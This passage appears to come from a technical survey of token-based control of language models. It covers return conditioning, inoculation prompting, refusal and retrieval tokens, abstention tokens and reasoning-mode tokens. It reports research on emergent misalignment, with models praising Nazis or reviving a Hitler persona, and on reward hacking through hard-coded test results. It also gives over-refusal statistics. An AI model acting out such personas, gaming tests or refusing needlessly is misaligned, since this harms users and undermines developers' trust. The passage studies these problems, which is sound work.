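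Asking for 1 would solve this problem, but *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that in other cases no target works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent, but whoever produced the data chose the bad action nine times out of ten. Successes from each action then make up 9 percent of all attempts (0.1 × 0.9 for the good one and 0.9 × 0.1 for the bad one), so each action accounts for half of the successes. A model asked for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time, although always choosing the good action would succeed 90 percent of the time.

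Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. The requested return must appear in the data with at least some probability α from every starting point. Each action must have one usual outcome, with a probability of at most ε that something else happens. And after each step, the target must fall by exactly the reward received. Then, for a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

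requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

If nothing is random, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested return on average. In the quiz, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, which makes the bound 2.2. When the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.2 gives no information. The actual gap is 0.9.

These conditions suggest that a prefix is safest when a fixed classifier grades a single reply, as in the toxicity experiments, because the score then depends only on the text. The conditions are harder to meet when the score depends on a user's reaction, the result of a web search, or facts the model doesn't know.

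Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose conditioning on an average return instead. They group recorded attempts that reflect the same behaviour and label each attempt with its group's average. In the quiz, all guesses, including the lucky ones, would get the label −3.5, and all abstentions would get 1. The highest label is then 1, and asking for it produces "I don't know".

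The groups are hard to form, because a group of "lucky guesses" would bring the problem back. The method, ESPER, trains two networks against each other. The first assigns attempts to groups so that the group helps to predict the agent's actions. The second uses the group to predict what the environment will do next, and the first is penalized whenever the group improves that prediction. If the group reveals nothing about the environment's chance events, the agent can reliably reproduce the group's average return.

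In a gambling task where a safe action always gave a reward of 1, an ordinary Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best, while ESPER averaged 1.0. On Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99. On the puzzle game 2048, they scored 0.57 and 0.81. Paster and colleagues designed these benchmarks to expose the flaw, so the results show that ESPER works where luck matters, but they don't measure how often luck matters in other tasks.

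### Asking for a score that the data rarely contain

The fraction 1/α in the bound reflects a separate difficulty, which arises even without randomness. Users want the best score, which is often the rarest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which a high return requires repeating a move that appears only a tenth of the time in the data. For a task of H steps, return conditioning then needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded attempts to learn the right first choice, or about ten billion when H is 20. Methods that calculate the value of each step from the value of the next need examples only of the individual steps. For the same reason, return conditioning cannot in general combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another.

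If the requested score never appears in the training data, Bayes' rule gives no answer because p(R | x) is zero. The model's behavior then depends on how the network extrapolates. Chen and colleagues found that on the Atari game Seaquest, asking for more than the best return in the data produced a higher return. This is encouraging, but training does not guarantee it.

Quark avoids most of this problem because its tokens are relative. With five quantiles, the top token always covers the best fifth of the pool, and better samples raise the score needed to be in that fifth. However, a user can ask for the best available text but not for a particular score. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse.

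### Inoculation prompting: labelling the trait to avoid

In October 2025, two groups published a method that labels unwanted behaviour during training and omits the label at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. To teach the models to write in capitals but not in Spanish, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, without changing the answers. They removed the instruction at test time.

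When the open model Qwen2.5-7B was told at test time to be concise, 75 percent of its replies were in capitalized English, a combination that never occurred in the training data. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, 96 percent of replies were in ordinary lower-case Spanish. Without the test instruction to be concise, the share of capitalized English fell to 35 percent.

The more serious use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour becomes harmful in unrelated ways. A model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis, for example. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause this, the broad misalignment almost disappeared. The models still wrote insecure code when prompted without the instruction, because it had described only the malice.

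Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model most where the data are surprising. If an instruction already makes Spanish likely, training on Spanish answers with that instruction should do little to make Spanish more likely elsewhere. To test this, they first taught a model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." Bob still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, so that the name Alice did not already make German likely, the same training made Bob speak German. A placebo instruction about writing code, which did not mention errors, also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. The instruction's meaning therefore matters, and a difference between training and test prompts isn't enough.

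Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. They tried four wordings of a training instruction that asked for code that passes only that test. Two of them left the model better at solving problems properly than before training, even though every example cheated. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics task, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts.

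Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked (coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions at all, so the check was useless. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The developer must also know which trait to name. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to produce the bad behaviour when asked for it.

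### Leakage beyond the instruction

That last result suggests that the trait is still in the model. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some other system prompts could bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in detail in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one experiment, they trained a model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when the question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the rate was close to zero without the instruction but nearly 100 percent with it.

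The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona at substantial rates. This is more troubling than the persona returning when a prompt asks for an unexpected character, since the model is then arguably doing what it was told. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona up to 90 percent of the time in others. GPT-4.1 models inoculated while learning to write insecure code gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

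A model trained with labels has learned two kinds of behaviour, and when the label is missing it has to infer from the prompt which kind applies. This affects an inoculated model, which receives no label, but not Korbak and colleagues' models, which receive an explicit "good" at the start. Any prompt that resembles the training instruction can shift the inference, even if it means the opposite. The effect is sometimes less severe. With a different inoculation instruction, about a well-known person from the twentieth century, the Hitler persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

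Leakage may also be milder when a model trains on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues raise this because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under harmless and opposite prompts. A replication found a similar benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

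Replacing the English instruction with an invented word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a model a new "quarantine" token to mark the unwanted behaviour. Every test prompt containing the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often increased it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

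*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that revive a trait most strongly put the model, before it writes anything, into an internal state close to the one that the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording does. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which restores the instruction after inoculation and trains the model to respond as it would without the instruction.

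## Tokens that announce a refusal, a search or a lack of knowledge

The model generates a decision token itself at the start of its reply, whereas a user has to supply a control code or a reward-conditioned prefix. The developer can still control the choice by setting how high the model's probability for the token must be before the token is used. The refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues are a simple example of this method, and their counts can be used to check how often the text matches the token.

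### Refusal tokens and thresholds

Jain and colleagues took ordinary instruction data, which pairs prompts with responses, and put a refuse token before each response that declines the request and a respond token before every other response. They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on this data in the usual way. The data combined general conversations from the UltraChat dataset with about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should turn down.

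CoCoNot sorts these requests into five categories, and only one, "safety", concerns harm. "Unsupported" requests ask for something the model can't do, such as opening a web page. "Incomplete" requests lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. "Indeterminate" questions have no settled answer, and "humanizing" requests treat the model as a person. A refusal can therefore be informative, as in Jain and colleagues' example of a user who asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". After the refuse token, the model generates an explanation that H. G. Wells wrote the book and that it appeared in 1897. After the respond token, it generates the claim that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

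At test time, the model computes the probability p of the refuse token and emits it if p is greater than a threshold T. If p is 0.3 for the Orwell question, the model emits the respond token and invents a date when T is 0.5, but emits the refuse token and corrects the mistake when T is 0.1. If the token were sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, the model would refuse about 30% of the time. The network is the same in all three cases. Without the token, changing the refusal rate would usually require training another model with a different share of refusals in its data.

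If p were an accurate estimate of the chance that a request deserves a refusal, the costs of the two possible mistakes would determine the best threshold. Let a be the cost of answering a request that deserved a refusal, and r the cost of refusing one that deserved an answer. Refusing is better when p × a > (1 − p) × r, which means

p > r / (a + r)

A threshold of 0.5 suits a developer who considers a wrong answer and a needless refusal equally bad, while a threshold of 0.1 suits one who considers the wrong answer nine times as bad.

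Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one for each category, which allows two threshold rules. Under category thresholding, the model emits the most probable refuse token if it belongs to a category the developer has selected and its probability exceeds the threshold. Under sum thresholding, the model emits the most probable refuse token if the probabilities of all five add up to more than the threshold. Suppose the 0.3 for the Orwell question consists of 0.15 for "incomplete", 0.10 for "unsupported" and 0.05 for "indeterminate". At a threshold of 0.2, the model refuses under the sum rule but answers under the category rule. A third method adds a constant to the refuse tokens' scores before the softmax. Adding 1 multiplies the odds of refusing by e, which would raise a probability of 0.3 to 0.54.

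### Results on CoCoNot

The CoCoNot test has 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Jain and colleagues used Llama-3.1 70B to judge whether each output was a refusal. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were right) and recall (the share of the 1,000 requests that the model refused). A model that refused everything would have an F1 of 0.841, because refusal is the right response to most of the requests.

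Training with the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 with no threshold set. The film reviewer example gave no reason to expect this, because a token at the front leaves the text unchanged in the ideal case. The gain presumably comes from how a real network learns from limited data. Jain and colleagues suggest that each time the model sees the refuse token with a refusal, it associates the two more strongly.

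Category thresholds raised F1 slightly further, to 0.946, and left the rate of wrongful refusals almost unchanged at 0.119. With one global threshold, that rate was 0.228. On the 379 requests that deserved an answer, the model wrongly refused about 45 with category thresholds and about 86 with the global one. A low global threshold makes the model refuse more in every category, including those where it already refuses too often. Category thresholds let a developer increase refusals only in the categories where the model refuses too rarely.

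The results also depended on borderline training examples. CoCoNot includes about 1,000 of these, which look like requests a model should refuse but should be answered. When the training data included them, training with the tokens gave better trade-offs between catching bad requests and refusing good ones than training without the tokens. Without such examples, a model could learn to refuse anything that looks like a CoCoNot question. Since CoCoNot has only one borderline example for every ten refusals, Jain and colleagues also built a balanced dataset based on the dates of news articles. They had a language model write 2,000 questions from articles published after Llama-3's training data ended, which Llama-3 should refuse, and 2,000 from earlier articles, which it should answer.

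The researchers blocked one category token at a time to test whether the categories work independently. This usually reduced refusals in that token's category and had little effect on the others. But refusals of humanizing requests were hard to suppress, partly because many of those requests also fit another category.

Some evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of refusal separately even without category tokens. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) derived one steering direction from refusals for lack of knowledge and another from refusals for safety. Adding either direction made models refuse more requests they would otherwise have accepted, though the effect was strong in Llama and only slight in Gemma. Which direction was added also affected the reason the model gave for refusing. Category tokens may therefore name a distinction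 that the network already makes to some extent.

### How often the text follows the token

The judge's verdicts give the adherence of each token directly.

| Token emitted | Judged a refusal | Judged a response | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
| Respond | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

The two error rates differ by a factor of five. Many of the 29 mismatches after a refuse token are disclaimers followed by answers. For example, the model might say it has no personal opinions and then recommend a restaurant. The judge is instructed to count such an output as an answer, although it begins as a refusal should. The distinction is also unclear in the training data, where a good refusal of a false premise supplies the correct fact. Some of these mismatches are therefore disagreements about what counts as a refusal, and the model may have done what it learned to do.

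That explanation doesn't cover the 46 refusals after a respond token, which are more serious for anyone who relies on the token, because an operator who counted refuse tokens would miss them. They may come from UltraChat. Jain and colleagues chose another dataset, Alpaca, for some experiments because it contains hardly any refusals, which suggests that UltraChat contains some. If any of those carried a respond token, they would have taught the model to refuse after it.

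Overall, the token matched the text in 1,296 of 1,371 cases, or 94.5 percent. Without seeing the token, a monitor that always guessed "refusal" would be right 77.7 percent of the time, so the token makes the output considerably easier to predict. But the token and the text could both follow from the prompt, as with the loathed film. The blocking experiment is better evidence that the token controls the text, because the token changed while the request stayed the same.

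The tokens also made the model's behaviour more consistent. When Jain and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the same prompts, the model was consistent 87 percent of the time with the tokens and 81 percent without them. If a refusal token were well calibrated, about 30 percent of the requests given a refusal probability of 0.3 would deserve a refusal. Jain and colleagues measured calibration errors and caution that the probability may not be perfectly calibrated, so they try a range of thresholds and choose one based on its results. It would be unsafe to apply the cost formula above without such a check.

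An ordinary first word can also signal a refusal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) collected 17 opening tokens that ten models used when they declined to answer for lack of knowledge, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". Two annotators read each candidate token with the ten tokens that followed it and labeled the sequence an abstention or an answer. They disagreed in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly because the model had started to answer and then declined. A trained refusal token puts the whole probability of refusing in one place. Without it, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of many opening words, some of which, like "I", also begin ordinary answers.

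### Deciding whether to search

A refusal token determines whether a model answers a request, and other decision tokens determine whether it searches for information first. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages and adds them to the model's input. Early systems did this for every question, even when the passages were useless. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to request passages with a token and to grade how it used them.

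Before each sentence, the model emits a retrieval token with the value "yes", "no" or "continue". If the value is "yes", the search system supplies several passages and the model writes a separate continuation for each one. It also emits three kinds of critique token:

- whether the passage is relevant
- whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all
- how useful the response is, from 1 to 5

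In Self-RAG, only the retrieval token is a decision about text the model has yet to generate. The support and usefulness tokens come after the text they grade.

Asai and colleagues got their labels by asking GPT-4 questions such as whether finding documents on the web would improve a given response. They collected between 4,000 and 20,000 judgments of each type and trained a smaller critic model on them. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90 percent of the time on most types. It then inserted tokens into 150,000 training examples, and the final model learned to predict these tokens along with the text. Asai and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the loss, so the model did not learn to predict them.

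The threshold works much as it does for refusals. The program divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of all the retrieval values and searches if the result is high enough. The default was 0.2, to encourage searching, and 0 on a task that required citations. To choose among the continuations, the program adds a weighted sum of the critique probabilities to each one's own probability:

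score = p(text) + 1.0 × relevant + 1.0 × fully supported + 0.5 × useful

A developer can change these weights without retraining. Raising the weight on support made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

The fairest comparison for Self-RAG is with a Llama 2 model of the same size that was trained on the same examples without the tokens and received passages at test time. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model got 54.9 percent right and the comparison model 48.7 percent. On checking claims about public health, the figures were 72.4 and 64.3 percent. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim, was 66.9 percent for Self-RAG and 5.0 percent for the comparison model. In the test that measured citations, the comparison model's answers scored slightly higher for correctness, 31.0 to 30.0.

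These results provide little evidence about the retrieval decision itself. Asai and colleagues found that always using the single top passage caused a large drop in accuracy on PopQA, but that change also stopped the model from choosing among several passages. Raising the threshold tested the decision more directly. The model searched much less often, and accuracy fell more on PopQA than on public health claims. The token therefore lets users control how often the model searches, but nobody checked question by question whether the model had searched when it needed to.

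Later work has mostly kept the decision and changed how the model learns it. *L-RAG* (2026) objects that Self-RAG needs specially annotated training data, so developers can't apply it directly to an existing model. L-RAG decides whether to retrieve from the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible next tokens. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a 2025 review of 35 methods found that such simple uncertainty estimates often matched or beat complex pipelines. *AutoSearch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model how many times to search. Its rewards balance answer quality against the number of searches, and a repeated search for the same information counts as an invalid action. After each round, the controller in *BELIEFRAG* (2026) can correct its evidence, search again, rewrite the query, answer,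 stop or abstain. These systems repeat the decision as evidence comes in, so an early mistake matters less than it does with a refuse token.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Search is one of many tools a model can use. A developer typically lists the available functions in the prompt, and the model either writes a structured call to one of them or answers in ordinary text. Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, added a decision token for this choice. Their model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Breeze, begins its output with either an "answer" token or a "use tool" token.

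The token made it easy to create negative examples. Chen and colleagues took a training example in which the model had called one of three functions and deleted that function from the list. The other two were presumably no help, so the right choice was now to make no call. An ordinary model would need a full written answer as its training target, but this model needed only the "answer" token. Chen and colleagues made 1,000 such examples.

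They measured how often the model's calls were correct and how often it made no call when none of the functions was relevant. The results varied with where the prompt listed the functions.

| Training | No needless call, separate list | No needless call, system prompt | Correct calls, separate list | Correct calls, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decision token | 49.6% | 39.6% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
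| Decision token | 37.5% | 47.5% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Decision token and no-call examples | 57.5% | 65.4% | 84.8% | 83.4% |

The token alone made the model worse at refraining in one format and better in the other. The model clearly improved only with the extra examples, and its calls then became slightly less accurate. As with refusal tokens, examples near the boundary seem to matter at least as much as the token. But the experiment can't fully separate their effects, because the no-call examples consist only of the token and couldn't exist without it.

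These tests use prompts where no function fits. It is harder to recognize when a tool fits but isn't needed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 task environments with easy, medium and hard versions, ranging from short multiplications to trillion-scale arithmetic. The six models they tested called tools far too often, with Llama-3.3-70B making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call avoided on an easy task.

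Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks, but it made the Llama models perform much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it said in ordinary words that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

Sun and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For labels, they made each model answer without tools and marked a task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly between 89 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. They then compared the probe's output with a threshold and, based on the result, began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This sentence works like a forced decision token and doesn't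 require retraining the model. The method reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. On a search benchmark, it removed up to 56 percent of calls with no loss of accuracy.

The title of their paper slightly overstates the evidence. The probe shows that the activations carry information about difficulty, and in arithmetic much of that information can be read from the length of the numbers. Within each difficulty level the probe still ranked pairs correctly at least 83 percent of the time, so it doesn't depend only on the contrast between easy and hard. But it predicts whether the model will need a tool, which often differs from whether the model decides to use one.

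Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured this difference by running each model without a tool, required to use it, and free to choose. When asked to describe people and things from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when required to search. When free to choose, it searched for 32 percent of the items and scored 0.85. Picking the better of the first two results for each item, with hindsight, would have scored 0.94 and used search for 39 percent of the items. The 0.94 overstates what any decision rule could achieve, because it benefits from chance variation between the two runs. When free to choose, Mistral-Small-3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, although searching every time would have scored 0.83, and Llama-3.2-3B always searched.

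The three runs also show that a tool often does not help when a model fails without it, which is a problem for labels based on failure. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved only 44 percent of the answers that had been poor or mediocre without it, and it made 32 percent of the good answers worse. Wu and colleagues could predict from activations whether a model needed help, usually more accurately than the model could when asked, but they could not reliably predict whether the tool would help. A model trained on failure labels would therefore produce a token that indicates need well but is a poor guide to whether a call is worthwhile.

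### Deciding whether an answer is known

When no tool is available, a model can still admit that it lacks an answer. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" token and taught models to use it without any labelled questions. They continued ordinary pretraining on a billion tokens of text and changed the target whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. Part of the target, λ, moved from the correct token to the new one:

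λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top prediction))

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target becomes 70 percent "France" and 30 percent "I don't know". If "France" is already the top prediction, λ is zero and a separate penalty discourages the new token. The correct token always keeps at least half of the target. "I don't know" can still be the top prediction at test time, because a model that is uncertain among many answers divides its probability among them, while the new token receives a share of the target for every kind of error.

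This token can appear at any position, so it is a decision token only when the answer would have come next. Cohen and colleagues tested it in that position by having models complete factual sentences. On PopQA, the original Mistral-7B got 35.5 percent right and the rest wrong. After training, it answered only about 26 of every 100 questions, but 78.1 percent of those answers were right. Per 100 questions, it gave nearly 59 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer correct ones. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the share of given answers that were right rose from 52.0 to 72.5 percent, with no loss of correct answers. A threshold on the probability of the first answer token raised that share to 70.4 percent, but only 41.1 percent of all questions were then answered correctly. The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because they stopped giving most of the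 correct answers they had given before.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that this training also made directions in the models' activation space predict correct answers more accurately and in earlier layers.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead took its labels from repeated attempts. The base model, Llama 3.2-3B, answered each training question five times, with different examples in the prompt each time. If k of the five answers were right, the question got a training weight of (k + 1)/6. If none were right, an "I don't know" token was added after the correct answer. The labels depend heavily on how the answers are marked. On the question set HaluEval, exact matching against the reference answer classed 67 percent of questions as unknown, while a language-model judge, which agreed with a human far more often, classed 48 percent as unknown.

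With the judge's labels, the trained model attached the token to 11 percent of its correct HaluEval answers, compared with 50 percent for an earlier method called R-Tuning. When the token appeared, the answer was wrong 92 percent of the time, but a randomly placed token would have marked a wrong answer about 70 percent of the time, because about 70 percent of all the model's answers were wrong. Accuracy was slightly lower with the token, averaging 37.0 percent across three datasets, compared with 39.2 percent when the model was trained with the same weights but without it.

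The same paper compared positions for the token and found that putting "I don't know" after the answer worked better overall than putting it before the answer or replacing the answer with it. When the token came first, nearly all of its probability fell at the start of the output, which the paper calls an "early and irreversible commitment". When it came last, the model could use the answer it had just written. A token at the end can't stop the user from reading a wrong answer, but it can warn them, and software could hide any answer that carries it.

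Reinforcement learning offers a way to teach abstention without special tokens. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns the same lower reward, a guess is never worse than "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. It instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. More generally, if abstaining earns r and the model is right with probability p, answering pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or

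p > (1 + r) / 2

If r is 0, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but if r is 0.5, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed that changing r shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the reward for each question according to how well the model's sampled answers agreed, and beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. The value of r acts much like the threshold on a refusal token, but the developer can't change it after training.

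Lowering a threshold risks losing good output along with bad. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in speech recognition and translation systems, which sometimes invent text for input that contains no message. Many of these systems already give the token that ends the output a higher score when there is nothing to transcribe or translate, but they still don't reliably stop. Raising that score further made invented text much rarer, but raising it too far deleted real speech and cut translations short.

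A model may also answer "I don't know" for reasons other than uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an extra option to logic problems and found that models chose it even when it was a random word. The word "Triangular" drew more than 30 percent of answers on one dataset, and replacing "Unknown" with other words changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. The paper tested prompts, and a model trained to use a token may behave differently. A useful check would be to train a second model with a meaningless token in the same position and measure how often the model produces it.

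### Is predicting the kind of answer a general method?

Jain and colleagues propose that predicting the kind of answer before writing it could be a general design pattern. Tokens that switch a model between long reasoning and a direct answer already follow it. Their own evidence covers refusals. It shows that a developer can adjust the refusal rate after training, mostly separately for each category, and that the token slightly improves the model's decisions even without adjustment. It doesn't show that the same would hold for other choices.

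Refusals are probably a favourable case for deciding before generating text. Whether a request is dangerous, asks for a web page or rests on a false premise depends mostly on the prompt, which the model has before it writes its first token. A reasoning model could also think before deciding whether a request is safe. Whether the model can answer correctly depends on what happens when it tries, and a token placed after the answer worked better for indicating this. Whether a search will help also depends on what the search finds.

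## Tokens that choose how long to reason

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, even when the question is easy. A hybrid reasoning model can also answer directly. In several designs, the model chooses between the two by generating a mode token as the first token of its output, which indicates either long reasoning or a direct answer.

Whether a problem needs long reasoning depends on what a particular model can do without it, so this choice is harder to label in advance than the choice to refuse. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answering with and without long reasoning and learns which earns more reward.

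### Learning the modes before the choice

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer with a "think" token or a "short" token. The model already imitated the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 before this training.

The first stage was paired distillation, in which the model learned from two answers to each question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long answer, which followed the token "think", and a small model built for concise mathematics wrote the short one, which followed the token "short". Because every question appeared with both tokens, the model learned what each token means but not when to use it.

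The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The chain rule splits the model's behaviour into the choice of a mode and the answer given that mode, and this stage had to improve both at once. The reward was 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long answer, and −1 for any wrong answer, with γ between 0 and 1.

If the model's short answers are right with probability s and its long ones with probability l, their expected rewards are 2s − 1 and (2 − γ)l − 1. The short answer pays better when

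s > (1 − γ/2) l

With γ at 0.5, for example, a model that gets a type of problem right 90 percent of the time with long reasoning should answer directly if it would be right at least 67.5 percent of the time that way. The developer therefore uses γ to set how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

### How a long answer dilutes its first token

Fang and colleagues built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a group of eight answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the model writes four short answers and four long ones, all correct. Each short answer gets a reward of 1 and each long one gets 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the short answers have an advantage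 of 0.25 and the long ones −0.25. The update should favour "short" on this problem.

However, GRPO averages over all the tokens in an answer. If L₀ is the mode token's contribution and L₁ to L_T are those of the T tokens after it, the answer contributes

L₀/(T + 1) + (L₁ + … + L_T)/(T + 1)

The mode token therefore has a weight of 1/501 in an answer with 500 further tokens and 1/5,001 in one with 5,000. Its influence is small in both cases, and about ten times smaller in the longer answer.

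A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Let q be the current probability of "short", and let A be the total advantage of the short answers in a group. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the long answers have a total of −A. A sampled token moves the balance between the two modes in proportion to how improbable that token was. If all short answers have 500 tokens and all long ones 5,000, the push towards "short" is proportional to

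A × [(1 − q)/501 + q/5,001]

The bracket is about 0.0018 when q is 0.1 and 0.0004 when q is 0.9. For the same A, a model that has drifted towards "short" corrects itself almost five times more slowly than one that has drifted towards "think". This fits what happened with ordinary GRPO. Within 120 updates, fewer than ten of the 1,024 answers in each update were long, and the model chose the short mode regardless of difficulty.

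The remedy is to take the mode token out of the average and give it a fixed weight α:

α L₀ + (L₁ + … + L_T)/T − β KL

The last term penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, as in Quark. Fang and colleagues set α to 1/1,000, which is five times the old weight in a 5,000-token answer but half the old weight in a 500-token one. The fix therefore seems to work mainly by making the weight equal across lengths, since the bracket above becomes 1/1,000 whatever q is.

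When Fang and colleagues raised α much higher, to 0.5, the model settled on modes faster, but it could assign a problem to long reasoning before its short answers had time to improve. With the smaller α, the share of long answers first rose, because long reasoning was more accurate, and then fell as the short answers improved.

### What the choice saves and costs

The table compares the original reasoning model with the trained hybrid. AIME is a hard American school competition, MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, Minerva Algebra contains mostly easier algebra problems, and GSM8K contains primary-school word problems.

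| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens, original | Tokens, Thinkless | Long reasoning used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

The model used long reasoning more often on harder tests, as intended. But the mode token can't account for all the token savings. On AIME the model chose "think" every time and still used 61 percent fewer tokens, because reinforcement learning had also shortened its long answers. Some of the savings on the other tests presumably have the same cause.

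The 4.2-point loss on MATH-500 may not come entirely from the choice either. With the largest distillation dataset Fang and colleagues tried, the long mode scored 83.6 percent before any reinforcement learning, already 2.5 points below the original model.

They also compared Thinkless with a router, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that estimated each problem's difficulty and sent it to a reasoning model or an ordinary one. The router sent only 47 percent of AIME problems to the reasoning model and scored 16.7 percent. A router has to estimate how hard a problem will be for another model, whereas Thinkless learned from its own successes and failures. On GSM8K, though, the router was slightly more accurate than Thinkless and used long reasoning slightly less often, scoring 85.9 percent with long reasoning on 2 percent of problems.

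After training, the probability of "think" on MATH-500 ranged from almost 0 for simple arithmetic to 1 for problems with several interacting conditions. A developer could presumably apply a threshold to this probability, as with a refusal token. Fang and colleagues describe the policy as well calibrated, but their evidence is the spread of probabilities and a few examples. They don't check whether problems with a probability of 0.7 benefit from reasoning more often than problems with a probability of 0.3.

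### Training the first token more directly

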